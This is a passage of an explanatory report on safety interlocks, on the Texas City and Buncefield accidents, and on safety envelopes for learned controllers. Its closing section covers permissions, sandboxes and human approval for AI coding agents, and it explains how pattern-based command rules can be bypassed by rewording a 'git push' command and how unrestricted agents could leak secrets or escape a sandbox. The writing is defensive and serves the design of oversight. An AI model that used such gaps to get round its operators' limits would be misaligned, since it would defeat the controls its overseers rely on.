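2. A *logic solver*, a computer or set of relays used only for safety, counts the votes. It needs two out of three, so it trips.
3. It cuts the current to a small valve that keeps compressed air in the inlet valve's actuator.
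4. The air escapes, and a spring closes the inlet valve.
5. The valve stays closed until somebody resets the interlock.

The inlet valve needs both current and air to stay open, so losing either one also closes it.

Voting is a compromise between two kinds of failure. If one sensor could trip the plant, a single false reading would stop production. If all three had to agree, a single dead sensor would disable the interlock. Suppose each sensor independently has a 2% chance of missing a high level. The chance that at least two miss it is

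3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = about 0.0012.

That is much better than 0.02, but only if the failures are independent. If a technician calibrates all three sensors from the same wrong data sheet, they may all be wrong at once.

### Process safety time

*Process safety time* is the time between something going wrong in the process and harm occurring if no safeguard acts. An operator has only the part that remains after the alarm sounds to respond. Suppose a tank has 90 cubic metres of empty space when its alarm sounds. Liquid entering at 550 cubic metres an hour fills that space in just under ten minutes, and at 900 cubic metres an hour in six.

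The operator might need one minute to notice the alarm, three to rule out a false reading and five to reach a valve and close it by hand. Those nine minutes are barely enough at the lower rate and three minutes too long at the higher one. An interlock that closes the valve in one minute lets in only 15 cubic metres at the higher rate. Training might save the operator a minute or two, but if the liquid took 30 seconds to overflow, even a highly trained operator would not be a reliable safeguard. A common rule of thumb is not to count on an operator's response unless at least ten minutes are available.

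### The design rules of IEC 61511

The international standard IEC 61511 covers the design and maintenance of interlocks in the process industries. Engineers estimate how much risk an interlock has to remove and assign it a *safety integrity level* (SIL), which limits the average probability that it will fail when needed.

| Level | Average probability of failure when needed | Time between accidents if the plant needs the interlock once a year |
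|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |

The interlock also has to be sufficiently independent of the normal controller. If both used the same sensor and its reading stuck at 50%, the controller could overfill the tank while the interlock did nothing. Separation lets engineers replace the controller, even with a machine-learned one, without relying on the new controller for safety.

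Technicians sometimes have to bypass an interlock to test or repair it. The standard calls for authorisation, a visible indication that the bypass is on, and other protection in the meantime. Even one week of bypass a year adds 7/365, or about 0.019, to the average probability that the interlock is unavailable, which is enough to rule out SIL 2.

Finally, the plant has to run regular *proof tests* to find hidden failures. A valve that has seized open looks just like a working one until it has to close.

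#### How often to test

Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until a test, and T the time between tests. If λ × T is small, the probability that the interlock has failed by time t after a test is about λ × t. This rises steadily from zero to λ × T just before the next test, so

average probability of failure = λ × T / 2.

If the interlock fails at a rate of 0.01 a year, yearly tests keep its average probability of failing when needed at 0.005, which meets SIL 2. Testing every four years raises that probability to 0.02, which meets only SIL 1. If the tank would overflow once a year without the interlock, this change cuts the expected time between overflows from 200 years to 50. A manager who postpones the tests saves money immediately, with no visible change in the plant.

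The formula also assumes that the tests are perfect. Suppose a yearly test finds only 80% of hidden failures, and the rest remain until the plant replaces the device after ten years. The average is then

0.8 × 0.01 × 1 / 2 + 0.2 × 0.01 × 10 / 2 = 0.014,

so the interlock no longer meets SIL 2. A technician can also leave a device disabled after testing it. If this happens after one test in 100, it adds about 0.01 to the average, and testing more often doesn't help. A limit is therefore only as good as the audit of the limit, which has to examine how people test a device as well as how often. Texas City had a test that missed a fault, and Buncefield had one that could leave a device disabled.

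### Texas City, March 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated lighter from heavier hydrocarbons. They pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours with the outlet valve closed. One operator had understood that he should not send the heavier product to storage.

The procedure called for a reading of 50% on a gauge that covered only five feet near the bottom of the tower. Operators usually filled the tower further, because if the level dropped too low, a low-flow interlock would shut down the furnace and interrupt the start-up. The tower had no interlock against overfilling, which the operators' practice made more likely.

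The gauge measured the upward force of the liquid on a submerged part. Once liquid covered that part completely, the force depended only on the liquid's density. As the tower warmed, the liquid became less dense, so the reading fell while the level rose.

| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
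| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The operators thought this was normal because they expected the level to drop during heating. One high-level alarm had sounded at 3:09 a.m., when the night shift began filling the tower, and stayed on all morning, so it gave no new warning. A second alarm never sounded because its parts were worn and misaligned. The operators also could not check the level through the sight glass, which had been too dirty to read for several years.

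Liquid finally began to leave the tower at 12:59 p.m. The hot outgoing liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming liquid, which made the contents of the tower expand faster. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled into the pipe at the top, and the pressure opened three relief valves. The valves protected the tower but sent about 51,900 gallons into a drum that was too small and had a stack open to the air.

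The drum's alarm failed as well. Technicians had often tested it by pushing its float with a rod, which showed that the alarm could sound but not that liquid could lift the damaged float. The operators learned by radio that liquid was escaping, but only about 20 seconds before the vapour exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, all of them contractors working in or near temporary trailers, and injured 180 others.

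#### The missing limit

BP had never set a safe upper limit for the level in this tower. The only safe limit in its documents was a pressure of 70 pounds per square inch, although BP had lowered the maximum to 40 two years earlier. The refinery also had a computer program that recorded when equipment went outside its limits, but nobody had activated its reports to managers. The program could not have reported the overfilling anyway, because the level had no limit. In the previous five years, the level had risen above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups.

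Even a simple trip connected to the faulty gauge would probably have prevented the accident. The first alarm was set at 72%, and the display still showed 78% ten minutes before the tower overflowed, so a trip at the alarm level would have cut off the feed hours earlier. But operators routinely filled the tower past that level, and they would probably have wanted to bypass the trip unless BP had also found them a safer way to start up.

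A 1993 hazard study listed the level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling, and a later review of the relief system cited them as a reason to consider overfilling not credible. BP still did not put them on its list of critical instruments, so technicians did not maintain them as critical. Before the start-up, staff reported that the gauge needed repair, but supervisors decided there was too little time. When technicians began to check the critical alarms, a supervisor told them to stop for the same reason, then initialled the form to show that they had finished.

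BP's own final report gave more weight to such lapses, identifying the failure of staff to follow procedures as a critical factor, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). Staff did break the procedures, but most earlier start-ups had also departed from them, so disciplining one crew would not have removed the danger. That December, a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, also overfilled during a start-up, after a newly installed level transmitter failed while the outlet valve was closed.

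### Buncefield, December 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at Buncefield, a large fuel depot north of London, began to receive petrol from a pipeline. The tank had an automatic shutdown, but it failed. *Buncefield*, a report by Britain's safety and environmental regulators (the Competent Authority), explains why.

The tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. The supervisors relied on three high-level alarms to tell them when the tank was nearly full, but all three depended on the gauge's reading, so none sounded. An independent switch near the top should then have closed the pipeline valves and sounded another alarm, but it did neither. By 5:37 a.m. petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, just after 6 a.m. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and might have done much more harm on a working day.

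The switch had a test lever. When the lever was horizontal, the switch worked normally. Raising it simulated a full tank and set off the alarm, while lowering it disabled the switch. The lower position existed because the same model could also detect low levels, which Tank 912 did not need. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal, but the installers seem to have thought it only prevented tampering, and they did not fit it. Without it, the lever could stay down after a successful test, or fall down later. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. This is safer than a padlock because nobody has to remember to put it back.

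The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but the same contractor maintained the gauge and installed the switch, and the same managers were responsible for both. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and did not always record the fault, so the operations manager did not know how often it happened. There had also been what were in effect long bypasses of the switches. In 2004 the depot kept Tank 912 in use for almost three months after staff knew that an earlier switch was not working, and another busy petrol tank had operated without such a switch for at least nine months.

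The control screen also had a red emergency stop button, but, like Knight Capital's $2 million limit, it was not connected to anything. Several supervisors did not know this. To stop the pipeline in an emergency, they would have had to telephone another terminal or have somebody activate a shutdown on the neighbouring site. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in that pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. An increase of this size cuts the time available to respond by more than a third.

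Even so, both accidents took hours to develop, and people would have had time to prevent them if they had known anything was wrong. They could have found the problem in both cases by comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the change in its level, much as Knight could have compared the orders leaving its router with those entering it. Later versions of Buncefield's gauge software could sound an alarm if a tank was filling but its reading did not change.

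Auditors had checked whether Buncefield had management systems, but not whether staff used them or whether the systems worked. In 2004, auditors advised the depot to ensure that the people managing contracts were competent for the level of risk, but it apparently did little in response. The depot's own evaluation of contractors covered their personal protection on site but not their technical ability.

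The official investigation board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* concluded that such sites needed high-integrity systems to keep fuel inside the tanks. The bunds (containment walls) at Buncefield had leaked badly, which is another reason not to depend on the last layer of protection.

### Production pressure and spending cuts

The CSB concluded that cost-cutting, a failure to invest and pressure to produce had made the Texas City refinery less safe. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, and Texas City nearly did. Its capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45% in a year. By 2004 the training department had half its 1998 budget and eight staff, down from 28. BP asked for another 25% cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager got less than half of that money restored.

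In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a senior executive that they would rely on people and procedures rather than new equipment wherever possible. They acknowledged that this left less room for human error, but it saved capital. They deliberately chose the kind of safeguard that the industry ranks as least reliable.

BP lost money on these savings, since the explosion cost it more than $1.5 billion. The incentives of individual managers explain them better than the company's interests do. Consultants who surveyed the staff shortly before the accident reported that managers watched injuries and budgets closely because these affected how they were judged at the time. The consequences of neglecting equipment might come later, when someone else was in charge. Executives took the refinery's injury rate, a third of the industry average, as evidence that it was safe. But that rate mostly reflects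 common accidents such as falls, so it is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

Competition may also have contributed, since the refinery's 1999 strategy was to cut costs "at an accelerated pace relative to other refiners". But a level trip on one tower would hardly have put BP at a disadvantage, so the two-firm game explains the general pressure on budgets better than it explains the missing interlock.

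There is less evidence of cost-cutting at Buncefield. The judge who sentenced the companies noted that prosecutors had not made it a major part of their case, and he attributed the failings more to slackness, inefficiency and complacency. The pressure came mainly from the volume of fuel, which had grown to four times what the depot handled in its early days. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes for 84 hours in a week. Managers tried to hire another supervisor, but the existing ones resisted because they would have lost overtime pay.

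### Company standards and legal duties

Under a company safety standard, the Texas City refinery should have replaced its open stack long before 2005. Amoco, which owned the refinery before BP, had a standard, first issued in 1977, that required refineries to replace such stacks when they made major modifications. In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum and stack with similar equipment anyway. It had earlier decided not to fund such work separately because it did not expect regulators to require it. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare as part of a project to reduce emissions, but BP chose a cheaper option. As the project's estimated cost rose from $6 million to $89 million, BP cut the project back to what environmental law required. In these decisions, legal requirements determined how much the companies spent, and their own safety standard had little effect.

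The law was not always effective either. The *process safety management* rule of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires plants with large amounts of hazardous chemicals to set safe limits, study hazards, maintain equipment and carry out an audit every three years. It doesn't prescribe particular interlocks, but it requires equipment to follow recognised good engineering practice, which can give voluntary standards such as IEC 61511 some legal force. BP was breaking this rule because it had set no upper limit for the liquid level in the tower.

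OSHA rarely checked whether plants followed the rule. Between 1995 and March 2005, its federal inspectors carried out nine planned comprehensive inspections in the industries it had targeted, none of them at a refinery. In the 20 years before the explosion, OSHA collected $77,860 in penalties from the Texas City refinery. Afterwards it found 301 serious and deliberate violations there and fined BP $21 million.

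The EU's Seveso directives require operators of the most hazardous sites to show regulators, in a safety report, how they will prevent major accidents. Britain applied these directives through its own regulations. The CSB found that British inspectors spent 80 to 150 days a year on each refinery and inspected all other covered sites at least every five years.

This stricter system did not prevent Buncefield, which belonged to the highest hazard category. The company that operated the tank had a contractor write its safety report. Its board, which met twice a year, never scrutinised the report, which described procedures that staff did not follow. Five companies were later convicted, with fines and costs of almost £10 million, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. Regulators, industry and trade unions also agreed on higher standards for all British sites that store large volumes of petrol,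 so no depot has to pay for an upgrade that its rivals avoid.

#### The US rules in 2026

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule to protect people outside chemical plants. Its requirements have changed repeatedly with the party in power. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) describes an expansion in 2017, cuts in 2019, another expansion in 2024 and a proposal in February 2026 to reverse nearly all of it. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would change the provisions on safer technology, third-party audits and employee participation, among others. The public comment period had closed by 7 August, and Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final rule later in the year.

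EPA argues that existing prevention programmes are sufficient because accidents declined between 2014 and 2023. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) objects that the main provisions of the 2024 rule had not yet taken effect. It also counts 335 accidents in that period that affected people or property outside the plants. Neither the decline nor the count shows how many accidents the rules prevented. A decline could also result from better equipment or lower production, so a good test would compare similar plants under different rules.

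Third-party audits may find faults that a plant's own staff overlook, but someone still has to repair them. BP's auditors had identified many of the weaknesses that led to the Texas City explosion. The refinery completed 95% of its process safety actions in 2002 but 79% in 2004, after BP stopped counting them towards bonuses.

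## Learned controllers inside safety envelopes

An interlock shuts down part of a plant at a limit. Engineers can also correct a controller's commands before the plant reaches the limit and let the controller keep running. This is most useful for *learned controllers*, programs that learn to run a process from data or by trial and error. Such a program may contain a neural network with millions of internal numbers, and nobody can check what it would do in every situation. Engineers instead verify a much simpler program that checks each command before it takes effect. The conditions this program maintains form a *safety envelope*.

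### Simplex: switching to a simpler controller

An early design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted to let engineers change industrial software without making it less dependable. Sha (2001) later summed up the idea in the title of an article, *Using simplicity to control complexity*. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's work, describe a complex controller that performs well but is less reliable, a simple fallback that performs worse but is highly reliable, and a safety check that switches between them.

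Suppose a tank overflows at 10 metres and a learned controller sets the inflow. The fallback closes the inlet valve, which takes two minutes, and the level can rise by up to 0.3 metres a minute while it closes, so the fallback has to take over by 9.4 metres. If the safety check runs once a minute, the level could rise another 0.3 metres between checks, so the threshold for switching to the fallback has to be 9.1 metres.

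Engineers have to prove only that the check and the fallback work, not anything about the learned controller. Even a controller that gave random commands could not make the tank overflow, though it would be useless because the fallback would take over so often.

### Shielding: blocking unsafe actions

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns which actions earn the most. It may have to cause an accident before it learns to avoid one. To prevent this, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use a *shield* that blocks unsafe actions during and after training. The shield can give the program a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the program's choice only when that choice is unsafe. Replacement also works on a program that has already finished training.

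Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither fill up nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To reduce wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add up to 6 litres before it can be closed again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The tank is still safe at 94 litres, but opening the valve then could fill it before the valve can be closed.

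To find such points, Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. They assume the environment makes the worst move the engineers' model allows, and the shield permits only actions after which the controller can still avoid an accident forever. Even for this small tank, the game has 602 states.

The shield blocks no more than it has to, given the model, but a vague model makes it block more. If the engineers knew only that the inflow was at most 4 litres a second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve above 87 litres. If the true maximum were 2, this would waste 6 litres of capacity. Underestimating the inflow is worse. If the engineers assumed a maximum of 2 and the true inflow were 4, opening the valve at 93 litres could put 105 litres into a 100-litre tank.

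A controller trained with a shield, which replaces its unsafe choices with safe actions, may never learn to behave safely by itself. If an unsafe choice earns the reward for the safe action that replaced it, the controller has no reason to stop making that choice. Alshiekh and colleagues could not guarantee that punishing unsafe choices would eliminate them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

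*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides software that automatically builds the model and computes the shield once, before training. It demonstrates the software in simulated grid worlds, where a program can generate the model from the simulation's code. Engineers at a real plant have no such code, and a model that nobody inspects would be a poor basis for a guarantee.

### Control barrier functions: slowing down near the limit

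A shield allows or forbids separate actions, such as opening a valve. Many controllers instead vary a quantity continuously, and for these engineers can use a *control barrier function*, written h. It is positive inside the safe range, zero at the edge and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, allow any command that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

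where α(h) is zero at the edge and increases with h. In other words, the system may approach the limit, but it has to slow down as it gets closer.

For the 10-metre tank, let h be the remaining margin (10 minus the level) and let α(h) be 0.1 × h per minute. The permitted rise is then as follows.

| Level | Remaining margin | Fastest permitted rise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 5 m | 0.5 m per minute |
| 8 m | 2 m | 0.2 m per minute |
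| 9 m | 1 m | 0.1 m per minute |
| 9.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.01 m per minute |
| 10 m | 0 | none |

If the level is 9 metres and the learned controller commands a rise of 0.06 metres a minute, the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the command is 0.3, the filter reduces it to 0.1, because Ames and colleagues choose the permitted command closest to the original. If the controller always commands a faster rise than the filter permits, the margin below 10 metres after t minutes is e^(−0.1t) metres. The level reaches 9.63 metres after ten minutes and 9.95 after 30, but never 10.

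Some earlier methods did not let the margin shrink at all, so a tank under their control could never have filled. The newer condition is much less restrictive but still slows filling. Going from 9 to 9.9 metres takes at least 23 minutes, compared with three minutes at a steady 0.3 metres a minute. Replacing the factor of 0.1 with 0.3 cuts the minimum to about eight minutes, but leaves less time to correct an error near the top.

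### How the guarantee can fail

The mathematics assumes that the controller adjusts its command continuously. If it adjusted only every 15 minutes, and the filter permitted a rise of 0.1 metres a minute at 9 metres, the level would reach 10.5 metres before the next adjustment. To keep the level within the limit, the filter has to update at least every ten minutes with a factor of 0.1, and at least every three minutes and 20 seconds with a factor of 0.3.

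The filter also needs a correct model of the process. If the engineers forgot a second pipe that adds 0.02 metres a minute, a controller that always takes the maximum will overflow the tank in about 18 minutes. The filter needs an accurate level reading too. If the gauge sticks, as the one at Buncefield did, and keeps reading 9 metres, the filter will keep permitting 0.1 metres a minute and the tank can overflow in ten minutes.

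Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system outside the safe range, the same condition drives it back. At 10.1 metres, for example, the level would have to fall by at least 0.01 metres a minute. This helps if the engineers set the limit some way below the point of damage, but not once fuel has spilled.

A safe command must also exist in every state that the filter permits. If the inlet valve has jammed open and the controller has no other way to limit the tank's level, no safe command exists. The filter also prevents only the harms that somebody has defined, so a limit on the level does not prevent dangerous pressure. Engineers therefore have good reason to keep a separate interlock even when they have a mathematical proof that the controller is safe.

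Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield works only in an environment that fits their model. If the environment does something the model rules out, the game counts as won. Engineers therefore have to trust the model instead of the learned controller. That is a good trade for a water tank, where they can measure the pipes, but less clearly good for a process they don't understand well.

### Google's data centres

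In 2016 Google began using a neural network to recommend settings for the fans, pumps and other equipment that cool its data centres. Evans and Gao announced the savings on behalf of Google and its AI company DeepMind in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (2016). Data-centre managers decided whether to follow each recommendation (MIT Technology Review, *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, 2018).

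Two years later, Google let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators had complained that carrying out the system's recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The system chooses new settings every five minutes. Operators would have had time to approve each change, but doing so would have taken up most of their working day.

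The controller reads thousands of sensors, predicts how possible actions would affect energy use, and discards those in which it has little confidence. Google checks the chosen action twice, first against the operators' list of constraints and then against a separate set in the data centre's local control system. If the AI breaks a constraint anyway, control passes automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also switch back at any time to the older rule-based controller, which serves as the fallback much as in Simplex.

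Google claimed that the direct system's savings grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, relative to earlier performance. Gamble and Gao acknowledged that Google had given up some savings by deliberately keeping the system within a narrow operating range, which they planned to widen as the technology matured. Widening the range over time is a reasonable answer to the complaint that an envelope wastes performance, if the evidence for widening it covers unusual conditions such as heatwaves and equipment failures as well as ordinary days.

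The savings are harder to assess. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that researchers had criticised the 40% figure for lacking peer review and reproducibility. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators could save. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without better public evidence, because the system may only predict the results of each option and pick the best. This hardly matters for safety, because the checks apply to the program's commands however it arrives at them.

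Jim Gao, who worked on both versions, founded Phaidra with two partners in 2019 to sell AI control to other operators, according to the company's *Built on operational expertise*. Google claims that in 2025 its data centres used 9% more energy than their computing equipment alone. This figure also reflects the design of the buildings and equipment, so it does not show how much an AI controller contributes.

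### Tests in two commercial buildings

The best public account of the method is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022), which describes a later project by DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane. The project used an algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres to cool a university campus and a building with shops, homes and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's usual controller ran the cooling plant on alternate days. After adjusting for weather and demand, the AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These are the developers' own results, but alternating the controllers gives a much better comparison than measuring the AI against past performance.

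The AI had to obey 59 constraints on its actions, such as the lowest setting for a pump, and 24 on the results, such as the water temperature over the next 15 minutes. Software can always enforce a limit on a setting, but enforcing a limit on a future temperature depends on a prediction, and Luo and colleagues found it impossible to guarantee. They trained several neural networks and added a margin to the average prediction, which was larger when the networks disagreed more. If the limit is 8°C, the average prediction is 7.6°C and the margin is 0.6°C, the AI discards the action because the total of 8.2°C is over the limit.

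The AI stayed within these predicted limits about as often as the old controller, which also broke them sometimes. That is good enough for keeping people in a building comfortable, but would not be for controlling an explosive process. The developers also retrained the networks every day, so the check changed too. A simple check that engineers verify once, as in Simplex, avoids this problem.

The constraints were hard to write. Facility managers could recognise a violation but could not list all the constraints in advance, and had never needed to state them so precisely. Some constraints conflicted, at times leaving the AI with no permitted action. Others forbade actions that the old controller took routinely. The developers and Trane had to relax them one by one. An envelope can thus reduce performance through mistakes in writing it as well as through deliberate caution, and developers can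 identify the mistakes only by closely comparing the limits with normal operation.

More recent evidence is still limited. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 test in a working data centre, in which Zhan and colleagues reported savings of 14% to 21%. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes testing each controller on a detailed simulation of the data centre before it is used, then replacing any unsafe action with the nearest safe one, much as a barrier function does. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. It also cites work in which correcting a controller's actions prevented far more overheating than adjusting its reward did. That supports putting limits outside the learned program instead of relying on its training.

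### A distillation column in Japan

The control company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR tried reinforcement learning in a more dangerous setting, a plant in Yokkaichi where a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation could not do this well, so they adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

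Engineers trained the AI on a simulator and checked its behaviour against past and live data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. *LC-Opt* (2025) recommends similar stages for data centres, including a "shadow mode" in which a computer records the AI's decisions without carrying them out.

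The AI controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that all the product met the required standards and that people basically only had to monitor the system. The plant's existing interlocks stayed in place, and the control system still worked with the emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. Rule-based limits also constrained the AI, and operators could switch it off. Staff recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that several operators phoned a manager during the trial to ask whether to switch it off, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

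ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the plant, formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) claimed that the system had cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control, counting only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. At a Yokogawa conference in 2026, an ENEOS manager said that the AI had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. The figures all come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The companies' accounts are also not fully consistent. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement cited, as a sign of robustness, that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but its later account describes a new version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the trial.

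The long run is still useful evidence that a learned controller can do routine work in a chemical plant. It is weaker evidence about the envelope, which matters only when the controller fails. The fallback may also have become less reliable. Staff said they could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation, but for these two valves that used to mean frequent adjustment by hand, and after four years some operators may have had little practice at it. The plant could test this by switching the AI off for a few planned shifts each year.

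### Why language and software are harder

In a tank, one number shows how close the system is to the limit. AI agents that write e-mails or change software have no comparable measure. The size of a software change is not a reliable measure of its danger, because changing one character in a program can delete a database.

It is also unclear what the nearest safe action would be. A filter can reduce a rise of 0.3 metres a minute to 0.1, but if an agent writes an e-mail that promises a customer an illegal discount, no simple calculation can make the e-mail acceptable. Another AI model could check the e-mail and might often be right, but engineers would then rely on a checker that is no easier to verify than the agent.

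A shield would have to allow for everything that might happen after the agent acts. The recipient of an e-mail might ignore it, forward it to a journalist or send money to a stranger. If the shield's model includes all of these possibilities, the shield will block almost every e-mail. If the model leaves some out, the guarantee does not cover them. Stopping the agent as a fallback may not be safe either, since it can leave work half-finished.

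The hardest problem is probably that nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures in advance, a problem that Mitchell and colleagues raised. The managers in Luo and colleagues' tests could not list every constraint even for a cooling plant, where the AI chose only 12 settings at a time.

Limits of this kind still work for quantities a computer can count, such as money spent, messages sent or files changed, and developers can also restrict an agent's permissions. But a spending cap won't block a fraudulent $20 purchase that falls within it.

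## Permissions, sandboxes and logs for AI agents

A company that uses an AI agent usually sets several limits on it. It lists the tools the agent may use and gives it passwords or access keys that open only what it needs. It runs the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the agent can reach only chosen files and websites. It may also cap the agent's time and spending, require human approval for a few listed actions, and log everything the agent does. Most of the public evidence comes from programming. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the actions agents took through the public interface of the AI company Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

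### One coding task

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug. The checkout charges for delivery on domestic orders above $50, which should be free. With a typical set of limits, the work might go like this:

1. The agent reads the checkout code. Reading changes nothing, so it needs no approval.
2. It edits the delivery rules. The developer has allowed edits inside the project's folder, because she can inspect and undo them later.
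3. It runs the shop's automated tests. She has written a rule that allows this command, so Claude Code doesn't stop to ask.
4. The tests need some orders to work on. The agent's access key opens a database of invented orders but not the real one.
5. The agent uploads its changes to a *branch*, a separate line of work on the code. An intermediary program checks that this is the branch set for the task and only then adds the real access key, which the agent never holds. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this arrangement.
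6. A person reads the changes and decides whether to merge them into the shop's main code.

A cap of, say, $10 and one hour stops the agent if it gets stuck repeating the same failed test.

Some of these limits are much firmer than others. The Claude Code program, not the AI model inside it, enforces the permission rules. It applies bans first, then rules that require approval, and then rules that allow an action, so a narrow permission can't make an exception to a broad ban. A request in conversation is weaker. If the developer types "don't push", an automatic reviewer treats this as a ban on uploading, but the ban can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models can also lose track of instructions during long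 working sessions.

Written rules can also miss commands, because they only compare a command's text with a pattern. A rule against commands that begin with "git push" misses the same upload if the agent puts an option between the two words. A sandbox's limits apply however a command is worded. The user chooses which files and websites commands can reach, and the operating system enforces those limits on every shell command and any program it starts, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out any secrets it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could change system files to escape the sandbox (Anthropic).

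Claude Code's shell sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files, so a company must either set permission rules for those tools or isolate the whole program. The University of Vermont warns its staff in a guide that a control on either the shell or the file tools does not automatically cover the other. Isolating the whole program still leaves some risk, because an agent with any outside connection can leak what it can read (Anthropic).

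Spending caps are simple to enforce, but not every company sets them. The software company that He and colleagues studied did not limit its engineers' spending on AI. Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $40 per working day. A cap of $200 a day would not have restricted the average developer but would still have stopped a runaway agent.

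### Why users stop approving each step

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% in August. Neither article gives the number of requests behind its figure. A high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of requests if one in 500 were dangerous.

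An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people with something to lose may be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

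Users push back more often on larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting work, but 3% of its requests to approve single actions. A rejection may only mean that the user preferred a different design, but it suggests that they read the plan. Approving one plan may therefore provide more oversight than approving 50 commands.

People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of February 2026, new users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, as they moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

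The study covered interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to The Greek Courier's reprint, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anyone who reached 750 sessions by February must have averaged about five a day, so these were very heavy users who may have differed from other users from the start. Manual approval was also the default setting, and some newcomers may not have changed it yet.

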